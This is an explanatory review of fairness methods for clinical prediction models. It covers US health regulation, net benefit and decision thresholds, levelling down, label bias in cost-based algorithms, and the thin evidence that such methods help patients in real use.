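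A hospital that buys a model also needs its vendor to disclose the inputs. Federal certification of health software has required developers to supply a "model card" describing a predictive tool's purpose, training data, inputs and known risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a government proposal to revise this requirement. The final rule of October 2026 cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026).

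In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, but it left the duties on decision tools in place. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the provisions affected. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex.

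A separate final rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the main ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, may prove more important. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS will no longer treat a practice as discriminatory because of its unequal effects alone. Few developers intend their model to miss more cases in one racial group, so unequal effects are usually the only evidence against it. The Title VI rule does not itself repeal the duties on decision tools, but it could make them harder to enforce in such cases. A hospital that adopts race-specific thresholds instead risks claims of intentional discrimination, because it deliberately treats patients differently by race.

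## What fairness costs in accuracy and in benefit to patients

Researchers usually report the downside of a fairness method as a loss of accuracy or AUROC, but neither measures whether patients end up better or worse off. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed heart attack and an unnecessary prescription, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold at which a clinic acts. Net benefit accounts for both the threshold and the seriousness of each error.

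### True and false positives on one scale

For N patients and a decision threshold t,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the last factor to an exchange rate. A doctor who orders a biopsy once the risk of aggressive prostate cancer reaches 10% accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each such cancer found, so one unnecessary biopsy cancels a ninth of a true positive. At a threshold of 20%, a false positive cancels a quarter.

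Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have the event, the threshold is 20%, and a developer changes the model to make it fairer:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 45 |
| False positives | 100 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Net benefit | 0.035 | 0.0275 |

The original model's net benefit is (60 − 100/4)/1,000 = 0.035, equivalent to finding 35 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The change lowers net benefit by the equivalent of 7.5 cases per 1,000 patients, even though it raises accuracy.

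### Why one threshold can suit every group

Let b be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and h the harm of treating one who would not. For a patient with risk r, the expected gain from treatment is

rb − (1 − r)h,

which is positive when r is above h/(h + b). That value is the best threshold. If the benefit is four times the harm, it is 1/5, or 20%.

This formula does not depend on a group's event rate or the spread of its scores. If the scores are calibrated in every group and treatment has the same benefits and harms in each, the same threshold maximizes net benefit in every group. Any other threshold would either treat people who can expect more harm than benefit or leave out people who can expect to benefit.

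This applies even to a change meant to help. In the last section's example, lowering group B's threshold from 20% to 14% reduces its net benefit from 0.029 to 0.025. If detecting 15 more cases is worth 75 more false alarms, then the 20% threshold was too high for both groups.

Groups need different treatment thresholds when the benefits or harms of treatment differ between them. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. The drug is worth taking for patients whose risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks in one group, that group's threshold would be 5%. Thresholds should also be adjusted when a model is miscalibrated. If patients with a score of 9% have an actual risk of 7.5%, a clinic that treats at a risk of 7.5% should set their cutoff at a score of 9%.

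### Statins for 5.8 million insured patients

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues tested this reasoning on US insurance claims in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022). They predicted who would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years among 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. The estimated event rate ranged from 8.3% in Asian patients to 13.6% in Black patients, and was 25.3% in people with chronic kidney disease, one of several illnesses they also used to define groups.

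They evaluated decisions at 7.5% and 20%, the thresholds in the US guidelines of the time. From trial results and the patients' average cholesterol, they estimated that a statin lowers anyone's risk by 27.5% of its starting value. At a risk of 7.5%, that is a reduction of 2.1 percentage points. Choosing 7.5% as the threshold therefore implies that ten years of side effects and inconvenience are as bad as 2.1 points of cardiovascular risk. For a patient at 15%, a statin lowers the risk by 4.1 points, which leaves a net benefit of about 2 points after subtracting the harm.

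In the first experiment, they compared standard training on all patients with three alternatives:

- a separate model for each group;
- penalties for differences between groups in AUROC or average loss;
- worst-group training (group DRO), guided by either AUROC or loss.

Standard training usually gave each group its highest AUROC. Separate models for each group came close in the larger groups, while the penalties and worst-group training typically did substantially worse. But in a few cases, separate models and the AUROC-guided version of group DRO gave slightly more net benefit than standard training, because their scores were better calibrated near the threshold. Pfohl and colleagues then moved each model's threshold to the score at which patients' actual risk was 7.5% or 20%. After this change, no method gave any group more net benefit than standard training did.

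The second experiment penalized violations of equalized odds across combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the standard model had slightly overestimated everyone's risk. Strong penalties reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. AUROC fell only modestly. Most of the loss in net benefit came from miscalibration, because predicted risks bunched around the average event rate of about 11%, which lies between the two treatment thresholds. In the extreme case, a clinic would treat almost everybody at a threshold of 7.5% and almost nobody at 20%, and either policy would equalize error rates across groups.

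Moving the thresholds to match actual risk recovered most of the lost benefit, but error rates then varied between groups about as much as under standard training, or more. The fairness penalty had equalized error rates largely by changing the risk level at which each group got treatment, without making the model better at finding cases in any group.

The study has weaknesses that could hide a small advantage for one of the alternatives to standard training. For about 82% of patients, follow-up ended before ten years without a recorded event because they left their insurer, died or started a statin. The researchers gave extra weight to similar patients with complete follow-up, which works only if the records include the factors that determined whose follow-up ended early. They also tried several network designs for standard training but only one for the penalties and group DRO. They calculated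 the threshold corrections on the test patients, so a clinic with few patients in a group should expect a less precise correction. These weaknesses would not easily explain the large losses under strong penalties.

### Levelling down

Parity criteria require two groups' rates to match but don't specify at what level. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) attributes levelling down to this omission. Developers normally look for the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing borderline decisions, where the model was least sure, reduces accuracy least. The resulting model therefore moves some borderline patients in the worse-served group from low to high risk, and some in the better-served group from high to low. Matching the rates by raising only the worse-served group's would mean changing decisions further from the threshold, which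 reduces accuracy more.

Their example is a lung cancer model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can flag more Black patients until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it with the same model only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient. The change in the first table, from 60 cases to 45, could be this kind of adjustment.

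Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on non-medical data. In each case the gap between groups closed because the lower figure rose and the higher one fell. They also cite research on computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap in true-positive rates but lowered the average rate in every group. Readers can't see such losses when researchers publish only the size of the gap.

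One proposed alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 70% of cases. This protects the better-served group from pointless harm, but it can still harm the other group. If the clinic reaches the minimum by lowering a threshold that was already right, as in the example of group B, the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of finding extra cases.

Researchers also disagree about how parity rules affect developers' incentives. Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalized odds would push developers to collect better data, but *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) cites an economic model by Fu and colleagues in which a firm that must meet a parity rule invests less in learning, which can leave everyone worse off. The paper also presents its own model, in which doctors care about their patients but also earn money by using AI. In that model,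 a rule requiring equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients even if the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the algorithm for them. These results are theoretical, and how often real developers behave this way is an open question.

### Measuring benefit group by group

Ordinary net benefit is a poor basis for comparing groups. A policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it leaves more people ill where the disease is more common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the event rate p and the share e of events that treatment prevents:

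subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + e × net benefit.

The term 1 − p is the share of the group who would stay well without any programme, so a group that never gets the disease scores 1.

They tried the measure on volunteers aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large research database. One model predicted type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people at a risk of 15% or more to a diet and exercise programme that prevents 58% of cases. The figures are per 10,000 people:

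| Ethnic group | No programme | Programme guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

With a model that used ethnicity as an input, every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian participants shrank from 421 to 373. Leaving ethnicity out made the model underestimate risk in Asian participants and reduced their gain from 55 points to 23.

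Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also considered referring a random 5% of people, which satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Random referral narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants by 25 points, but it left both groups worse off because so many of the referrals were unnecessary.

A second model selected people for lung cancer scans at a six-year risk threshold of 1.5%. The gains were smaller, partly because screening prevents only about a fifth of lung cancer deaths. The gap between the most and least deprived fifths of participants fell from 42 to 38.

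A narrowing gap is limited evidence of a good model, because even a mediocre one could narrow it. Most of the gap comes from how common the disease is, and people at higher risk have more to gain from prevention. The measure is better suited to checking whether a programme widens existing inequalities. The calculation also assumes that the diabetes programme works equally well in every ethnic group. White people made up 94% of participants, leaving roughly 10,000 Asian and 7,600 Black participants, few of whom developed the disease within five years.

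### Why some studies find almost no loss

The emergency admission models in Boston became better calibrated or missed fewer patients, and their AUROC changed by no more than 0.01. This does not contradict the statin study, because the two had different goals. Multicalibration moves scores towards patients' actual risks, so it can increase net benefit. Lowering the false-negative rate in the group where it is highest doesn't require worse results for anyone else. But equalising error rates between groups with different event rates usually moves scores or thresholds away from the ones that serve patients best.

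A small fall in AUROC can also hide a larger loss, as the strong penalties in the statin study showed. The medical imaging penalty that Kurian and colleagues tested is the best counterexample so far, but we can't tell from its small loss of AUROC how much benefit patients would lose.

Sometimes a fairness method barely reduces accuracy because it does little to make the model fairer. *FairSelect* (2026) applied many fairness methods, one at a time, to models that predict stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation. AUROC fell by only 0.011 on average, but only 22.3% of the runs narrowed the equalized odds gap between intersectional subgroups. On average, the gap grew by 0.072.

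### When cost stands in for need

The case for standard training assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm for which this assumption failed. The algorithm helped US health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital studied, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

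The algorithm predicted the next year's health-care costs and did not use race. It was fair by the usual test, since Black and White patients in the top 5% of scores had similar average costs the following year ($35,541 and $34,059). Yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so even an accurate forecast of cost would understate their needs. Likely reasons for the lower costs are barriers to getting care, and distrust or bias once patients got it.

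To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely cited figure is not a realistic target, because the swaps relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be. Retraining gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Among patients with the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the model was trained on total cost and 26.7% when it was trained on chronic conditions. The top 3% under the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model, which is a loss only if the aim is to find expensive patients.

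Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by more than 80%.

Net benefit calculated from costs would not have exposed this error. A parity penalty could have led to more Black patients being selected, but a model trained on cost would still have ranked those with the highest spending first. Changing the outcome the model predicts addresses the cause, and Pfohl and colleagues likewise recommend checking calibration against a measure free of the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool for choosing between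 candidate outcomes. Its developers report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the less biased outcome.

When cost is the only recorded outcome, leaving out some inputs can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two cost models on the synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One used all the inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only current health. However many places were available, using the simpler model enrolled more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

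Past spending predicts future spending even between two equally sick people, so using it as an input favours the one with better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, after accounting for the other inputs, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. Usually nobody can check the correlation with the true outcome, so the developer has to argue for its sign from knowledge of how patients get care.

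### When there are too few places

The threshold argument also assumes that a clinic can treat everyone above the threshold. A support programme or a scanner has limited capacity, so giving one patient a place means refusing another.

A clinic can then equalize detection while losing few or no cases overall. In the first section's example, 200 patients in group A and 500 in group B have a score of 50%. Suppose a clinic has 350 places and assigns them to these patients by lottery. On average, group A gets 100 places and group B gets 250, so the clinic finds 28% of group A's cases and 42% of group B's. If the clinic instead reserves 131 places for group A and 219 for group B, it finds about 36% of the cases in each group. The expected total is still 175 cases, because every place goes to someone with a 50% risk.

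When scores vary, giving one group more places means selecting lower-risk patients from further down its list. The loss from the first few transfers is small, because the last patient selected from one group and the first one left out of the other have nearly the same risk, but each further transfer loses more.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measured this trade-off for lung cancer. Without a limit, their models would have sent nearly 5% of people for a scan, so they capped the figure at 3% and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. Switching from the thresholds that were best overall to those that were best for the most deprived fifth raised that fifth's subgroup net benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the average for the whole population by 0.8 per 10,000. The researchers call the overall differences very small. But if the fifths are equal in size, the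 other four must have lost about 2 per 10,000 on average, which makes their total loss roughly twice the most deprived fifth's gain. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on values, and adding scanners would make the question less pressing. Pfohl and colleagues want the people affected to take part in such decisions.

### The best case for equal error rates

*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) defines fairness as giving people with comparable clinical need comparable chances of being correctly prioritised. Someone who is going to have a stroke would naturally want this.

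The demand for equal true-positive rates is most convincing when a model has less information about one group. For example, if members of a group seldom have blood tests, the model might give them all the group's average risk of 6%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but at a treatment threshold of 7.5% the clinic treats none of the group and misses every case, while it finds 60% of cases in a group with fuller records. Net benefit is calculated from the information available, so it gives no reason to change the threshold. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that calibration checks overlook such differences in how well a model discriminates between higher-risk and lower-risk patients. Comparing true-positive rates reveals the problem, and if the tests are missing because of poor access to care, the group has a strong claim to something better.

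However, a parity penalty does not provide the missing blood tests. Without more information, the clinic could reach 60% in the first group only by treating 60% of its members at random. It could also achieve parity by no longer treating the second group. The sensible response is to test more people in the first group. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures as a warning that an algorithm may be harming a group, but object to using them to choose which model to deploy.

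Parity in the decision itself is easier to justify when flagging more people does little harm, as when a false alarm leads only to a phone call from a nurse. It is also easier to justify when places are scarce, because the clinic is already turning away patients who would benefit and has to choose which of them to leave out.

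## Where the methods have been tested

Evidence on any harm fairness methods do to patients, including the statin study, comes from running models on the records of people whose outcomes researchers already knew. In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) searched five databases up to September 2024 and kept 467 papers on fairness in medical AI, all of which used retrospective data.

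Of these papers, 200 only looked for bias and 267 also tried to reduce it. Of those 267 papers, 176 (66%) intervened during training, 96 (36%) changed the data beforehand and 31 (12%) adjusted a finished model; some did more than one of these. The most common training method was a fairness penalty or constraint (73 papers). Of the 31 papers that adjusted a finished model, 19 set separate decision thresholds for different groups.

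Researchers have therefore done the least work on adjusting a model's output, the only option open to a hospital that buys a closed product. Only 19 papers compared existing methods from different stages, so we can rarely tell whether an elaborate training method outperforms a change of threshold on the same patients.

*Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 studies of health records up to December 2023, leaving out medical imaging. Fifteen tried to reduce bias, 11 by changing the data and only one by post-processing. No hospital had put any of the studies' models into use.

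### A few public data sets

Two thirds of the papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed (308) used only public data. The papers drew on 241 public data sets, but 226 of these appeared in fewer than five papers each. The most popular were:

| Data set | Contents | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | Boston hospital records | 24 using fixed tables, 9 using measurements over time, 6 using text |
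| ISIC | Images of skin lesions | 20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford chest X-rays | 18 |
| MEPS | US survey of medical spending | 13 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin photographs with skin types | 13 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston chest X-rays | 13 |
| ChestX-ray8 and ChestX-ray14 | Chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health | 12 |
| Heritage Health | Insurance records from a prediction contest | 11 |

Public data let other researchers check a result, but the MIMIC records and X-rays all come from one hospital, and the patients in MIMIC-III were there between 2001 and 2012. Papers that use the same patients are not independent tests. A method could do well in all of them because of how that hospital recorded race or decided whom to admit.

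The evidence is also geographically narrow. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Of these, 29 (83%) used US data, and the other six came from Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the Netherlands.

### Patient groups and specialties

Race or ethnicity featured in 56% of the papers Liu and colleagues reviewed, sex or gender in 52% and age in 30%. A smaller review by Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, found a similar pattern in 73 studies, of which 19% compared patients by any socioeconomic measure and only 8% by insurance. They point out that caste in South Asia, or the urban-rural divide in Africa, may matter more than the categories researchers use in the United States.

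Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, doctors and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care. One predicted which laboratory tests would be unnecessary, one looked for a rare heart condition, and one predicted readmission. The interviews identified 11 groups that might be at risk, most defined by patients' social circumstances or health. Interviews can't show that a tool works worse for these groups, but they give an auditor a better list of groups to check than those defined by race, sex and age alone.

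Liu and colleagues found fewer than five fairness papers each in anaesthesiology, haematology, rheumatology, immunology, rehabilitation, occupational health, oral health, family medicine, and ear, nose and throat medicine. Oral health had one, although an earlier review found about 200 studies of AI in that field by 2020. The gap in family medicine is probably smaller than it looks, because a model that family doctors use for statin decisions would usually count as cardiology. Cardiology was the largest category in the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, with 23% of the studies.

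### Why most studies report success

Of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, 30 (86%) reported that their method reduced bias, three reported that it was ineffective, and two reported no visible effect. Chen and colleagues found improvements in 12 of 15 studies. The broadest comparisons are hard to reconcile with these figures. Pfohl and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, methods meant to help the worst-served group did no better than standard training on hospital records, and Zong and colleagues found no significant winner among ten alternatives on medical images.

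This is partly because each study used its own definition of "effective". Gadhoumi and colleagues found no shared definition or threshold, and no study had consulted patients or other stakeholders about how large a reduction would matter. Their tally is also rough. It lists the work of Obermeyer and colleagues among the studies with no effect, although training the algorithm in that work on chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% of scores.

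Whether a correction appears to succeed can depend on which metric a researcher reports. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compared two corrections in 48 test runs on simulated patients with 16 diseases. Using separate thresholds for each group narrowed the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group's scores narrowed the gap in only 19 runs, with an average effect close to zero, but it produced better-calibrated scores. We can't estimate the size of these effects in real patients from simulated data, but the conflict between equalized odds and calibration is the one that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

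Some methods act so directly on a fairness metric that it is almost certain to improve. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a study by Li and colleagues of heart attack and stroke prediction in 109,490 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. To reduce bias against women, they added copies of the records of women who had the event, but not of women who didn't. With logistic regression, the gap in true-positive rates fell from 0.136 to 0.027. Like reweighing, this can raise scores that were already accurate, so the smaller gap doesn't show whether women's predicted risks became more accurate. A calibration check could show this, but of the 435 papers in Liu and colleagues' review that measured fairness between groups, only 14 (3%) considered calibration.

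A method can also look more successful when it is compared with a weak baseline. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (2020) compared a new model with three older severity scores. It found significant racial bias in two of the older scores but none in the third, APACHE, or in the new model. The new model ranked patients better than all three, as expected of a newer technique. Comparing it with the same model under standard training would have been a better test of any step taken to reduce bias. A knee osteoarthritis study in the lifecycle review balanced the numbers of men and women but never compared the result with a model trained on the original data.

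Selective publication probably adds to the effect, as Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect. If a method did nothing, chance would narrow the gap in half of all attempts and widen it in the other half. A team that tried five independent versions and published the best would then report a narrower gap 97% of the time. The FairSelect study reported all its runs, and only 22% of them narrowed the gap.

### Tests at a second site

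A method tested on only one data set can also look better than it is. Chen and colleagues found that only five of their 20 studies used a second data set, and the adversarial training studies showed that a gain in fairness can easily disappear at another hospital. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) examined predictions of prolonged opioid use in data from Stanford and the US veterans' health system, and concluded that differences between populations can distort decision thresholds and lead to unequal benefits.

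The lifecycle review rated 16 studies published between 2018 and October 2024 on how well their authors had validated them. It classed 11 as preliminary technical evidence and five as clinical validation, and none had reached clinical implementation. These are the five:

| Task | Difference the study tried to reduce | Test on outside data | Check of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart disease and fractures | Between patient subgroups | No | Yes |
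| Screening for COVID-19 | Between hospitals | Yes | Not a main measure |
| Reading breast cancer slides | Between laboratories' stains | Yes | No |
| Outlining skin lesions | Between skin colours | Yes | Not reported |
| Rating surgeons' skill from video | Between groups of surgeons | Yes | No |

The first study, by Barda and colleagues, was the only one to check calibration in patient subgroups, and all its patients came from one organisation. The skin study was the only one that both used outside data and compared patients by a personal characteristic, but its task was to trace the edge of a lesion, not to predict risk. No study checked subgroup calibration on outside data, though Kapash and colleagues later came close with their corrections for average error.

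Several of the 11 weaker studies had little to do with fairness between patients. One of these looked for errors in radiotherapy plans, and its "minority" was 12 faulty plans. The review also left out studies that used MIMIC data mainly for technical benchmarking, so its ratings do not describe the whole field.

### From past records to general use

Duke Health, a US health system, divides the testing of a clinical algorithm into four stages, which Gadhoumi and colleagues used to sort their studies. Each stage could answer a different question about fairness:

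| Stage | What happens | What it could show about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | Researchers test the model on past records | Whether a method narrows a gap in old data |
| Silent evaluation | The model scores current patients, but staff do not see the scores | Whether the gap stays narrow in current patients, using only the data available at the time |
| Effectiveness evaluation | A small group of staff use the model, and researchers compare it with existing practice | Whether staff respond to alerts equally, and whether each group benefits |
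| General deployment | The model runs throughout the health system, with regular checks | Whether a gap reopens as patients, treatments or records change |

All 35 studies stopped at the first stage, and the review's results show that nobody had tested any of the methods prospectively. The review's abstract is confusing on this point because it places most of the methods in "development and silent evaluation".

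Silent evaluation matters particularly for methods that need a patient's group. If clerks often record race after admission, a test on past records would apply the right threshold to patients whose race would still be missing from the live system. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than the stages before and after it. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to develop guidance for such trials, would like them to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

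Prospective testing is feasible on a large scale. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) tested a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours on past and current patients from 21 US hospitals. The model used no fairness method, but a debiased model could be tested the same way.

The third stage needs more patients, because a trial large enough to detect a model's overall benefit gives a much less certain result for each group. Detecting a difference in benefit between two equally large groups takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall benefit of the same size, and about 11 times as many if one group makes up only 10% of the patients. Trials of clinical AI are no longer rare. Han, Acosta and colleagues found 86 in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, and 81% of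 them had positive main results. But a trial designed to detect the average benefit would usually be too small to compare the benefit between groups.

The last stage depends on reliable monitoring. Roy and colleagues simulated an alarm that tracks the equalized odds gap over time and goes off when the gap stays above its usual level. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the sample of simulated patients than on the disease. A hospital that copied another's alarm setting could therefore miss a growing gap or investigate a false alarm.

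### An audit at UC Davis

The University of California, Davis, audited a model that its care managers use to find patients who may need extra support. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine-step procedure, BE-FAIR. Before anyone builds a model, the team sets explicit goals for health equity. It then brings in people who know the affected communities and reviews how the health system has treated those communities. Later steps include comparing the model's performance between groups, training outreach staff and monitoring the model over time.

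The model estimates the risk of an unplanned hospital admission or emergency visit in the next 12 months. Staff review patients who score 60 or more, a threshold that the team chose to suit the number of people available to contact them. The audit covered 114,311 patients. The results for hospital admissions in the four largest groups were:

| Group | Patients | Admitted | True-positive rate | PPV |
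|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68,061 | 4.4% | 39% | 20% |
| Hispanic | 15,806 | 4.9% | 35% | 25% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 15,172 | 3.6% | 30% | 21% |
| Black | 6,207 | 8.9% | 51% | 34% |

The model overestimated risk overall because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without an event. The overestimate was smaller for some groups. When converted from log odds, the published results suggest that Black and Hispanic patients had about 14% higher odds of admission than white patients with the same score, and that people in the least healthy neighbourhoods had about 19% higher odds than those in the healthiest.

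These results show the conflict between calibration and equal error rates in a working programme. The model's calibration put Black patients at a disadvantage, because their scores were too low relative to white patients' scores. But the model favoured Black patients on equal opportunity, because it identified a larger share of those who later went into hospital than it did among white patients. Correcting the difference in calibration would widen the difference in the share identified.

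The team changed neither the scores nor the threshold. UC Davis Health announced that the team had identified the "ideal threshold percentile to reduce this underprediction", but a threshold cannot change a prediction, and Gupta and colleagues report that staff kept the existing threshold. The team instead changed the work around the model. For example, staff received training in collecting data from patients with memory problems, and they phoned people at different times of the month. These changes are sensible, but Gupta and colleagues do not report whether patients in any group did better afterwards.

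The audit also shows that even a large health system may be unable to estimate a model's performance precisely in its smallest groups. Over a year, 550 Black patients were hospitalized, giving a confidence interval of 47% to 55% for the model's true-positive rate in that group. Only 25 American Indian or Alaska Native patients were hospitalized, and the interval for them was 28% to 69%. A year of silent evaluation at the same health system would leave about the same uncertainty. Nearly 10% of patients had no recorded race or ethnicity, which would complicate any correction that depended on it.

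### Evidence from models in use

No prospective study or trial of a debiased clinical model appears to have been published by late 2026. The New York team did not report using its group thresholds in patient care. The newer studies of multicalibration in Boston and of reweighting for readmission used existing records. The clearest example of a fairness change that has reached patients is the kidney function equation without race, but it is a new formula rather than one of the training or correction methods.

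The closest evidence from clinical use comes from CHARTwatch, an ordinary early warning model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care on general medical wards. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* summarises a 2025 study by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, who compared patients at a large academic hospital before and after the hospital introduced the model in late 2020. The model's true-positive rate was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood, but it gave more false alarms for the oldest patients.

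Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, with no significant differences within the subgroups. Most strikingly, the share of patients experiencing homelessness with a new code status order, which records whether to attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. This could be better care for a neglected group, as the summary describes it, if doctors had started asking these patients what they wanted, but the figures don't show what the patients chose or how the conversations went. The hospital also lacked reliable data on race, and a comparison of two periods cannot separate the model's effect from other changes on the wards.

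San Francisco General Hospital Foundation's *Predictive Analytics Case for Support* (2023), a fundraising document, credits predictive analytics with eliminating the "equity gap" between Black heart patients and others. The programme also connected patients with help for problems such as unstable housing and drug use, which could account for most of the improvement. The document reports no comparison group and gives no indication that the model used a fairness method.

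Many hospitals use models without knowing how well they work for different groups. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, has sold its Deterioration Index to hundreds of hospitals without reporting its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023). In that study, Byrd and colleagues tested the index at eight hospitals in the American Midwest and found that its bias measures were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Healthcare Dive reported in January 2025, citing a survey in *Health Affairs*, that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have tested their models.

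### Foundation models and language models

The reviews contain little evidence on the newest kinds of model. Gadhoumi and colleagues deliberately stopped at November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT changed the field. Liu and colleagues included studies of generative AI, most of which examined how prompt wording affected the way a model's answers represented different groups. Studies that tried to reduce bias in language models mostly changed the data. None of the generative AI studies fitted separate models to subgroups or corrected the output afterwards. Liu and colleagues' search ended in September 2024, so it missed the models that hospitals could use today.

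Some of the older methods should also apply to foundation models. A developer who uses a foundation model to encode X-rays usually trains a small classifier on the encodings, and can reweight the patients or recalibrate the scores as with any other model. Glocker and colleagues, among others, have measured gaps between groups when studying chest X-ray foundation models, but we can't tell from their results how well such corrections would work.

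Language models are harder to correct because they often give advice in words, without a score to recalibrate or a threshold to move. Measuring their bias also takes a different approach. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (2025), doctors rated a model's answers and noted possible bias, without using a fairness metric. A doctor might spot an offensive assumption this way, but could not tell from single answers whether a model recommends a heart test less often for women than for men.

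Counterfactual testing can show whether a patient's sex or race affects a model's advice. The researcher gives the model the same case many times, changes only that detail, and counts how often the advice changes. Seven of the papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed used counterfactual measures, though not necessarily on language models. A change in advice can be correct, because a patient's sex can affect the real risk of disease. To judge whether a change is justified, the researcher needs data on what happened to similar patients.
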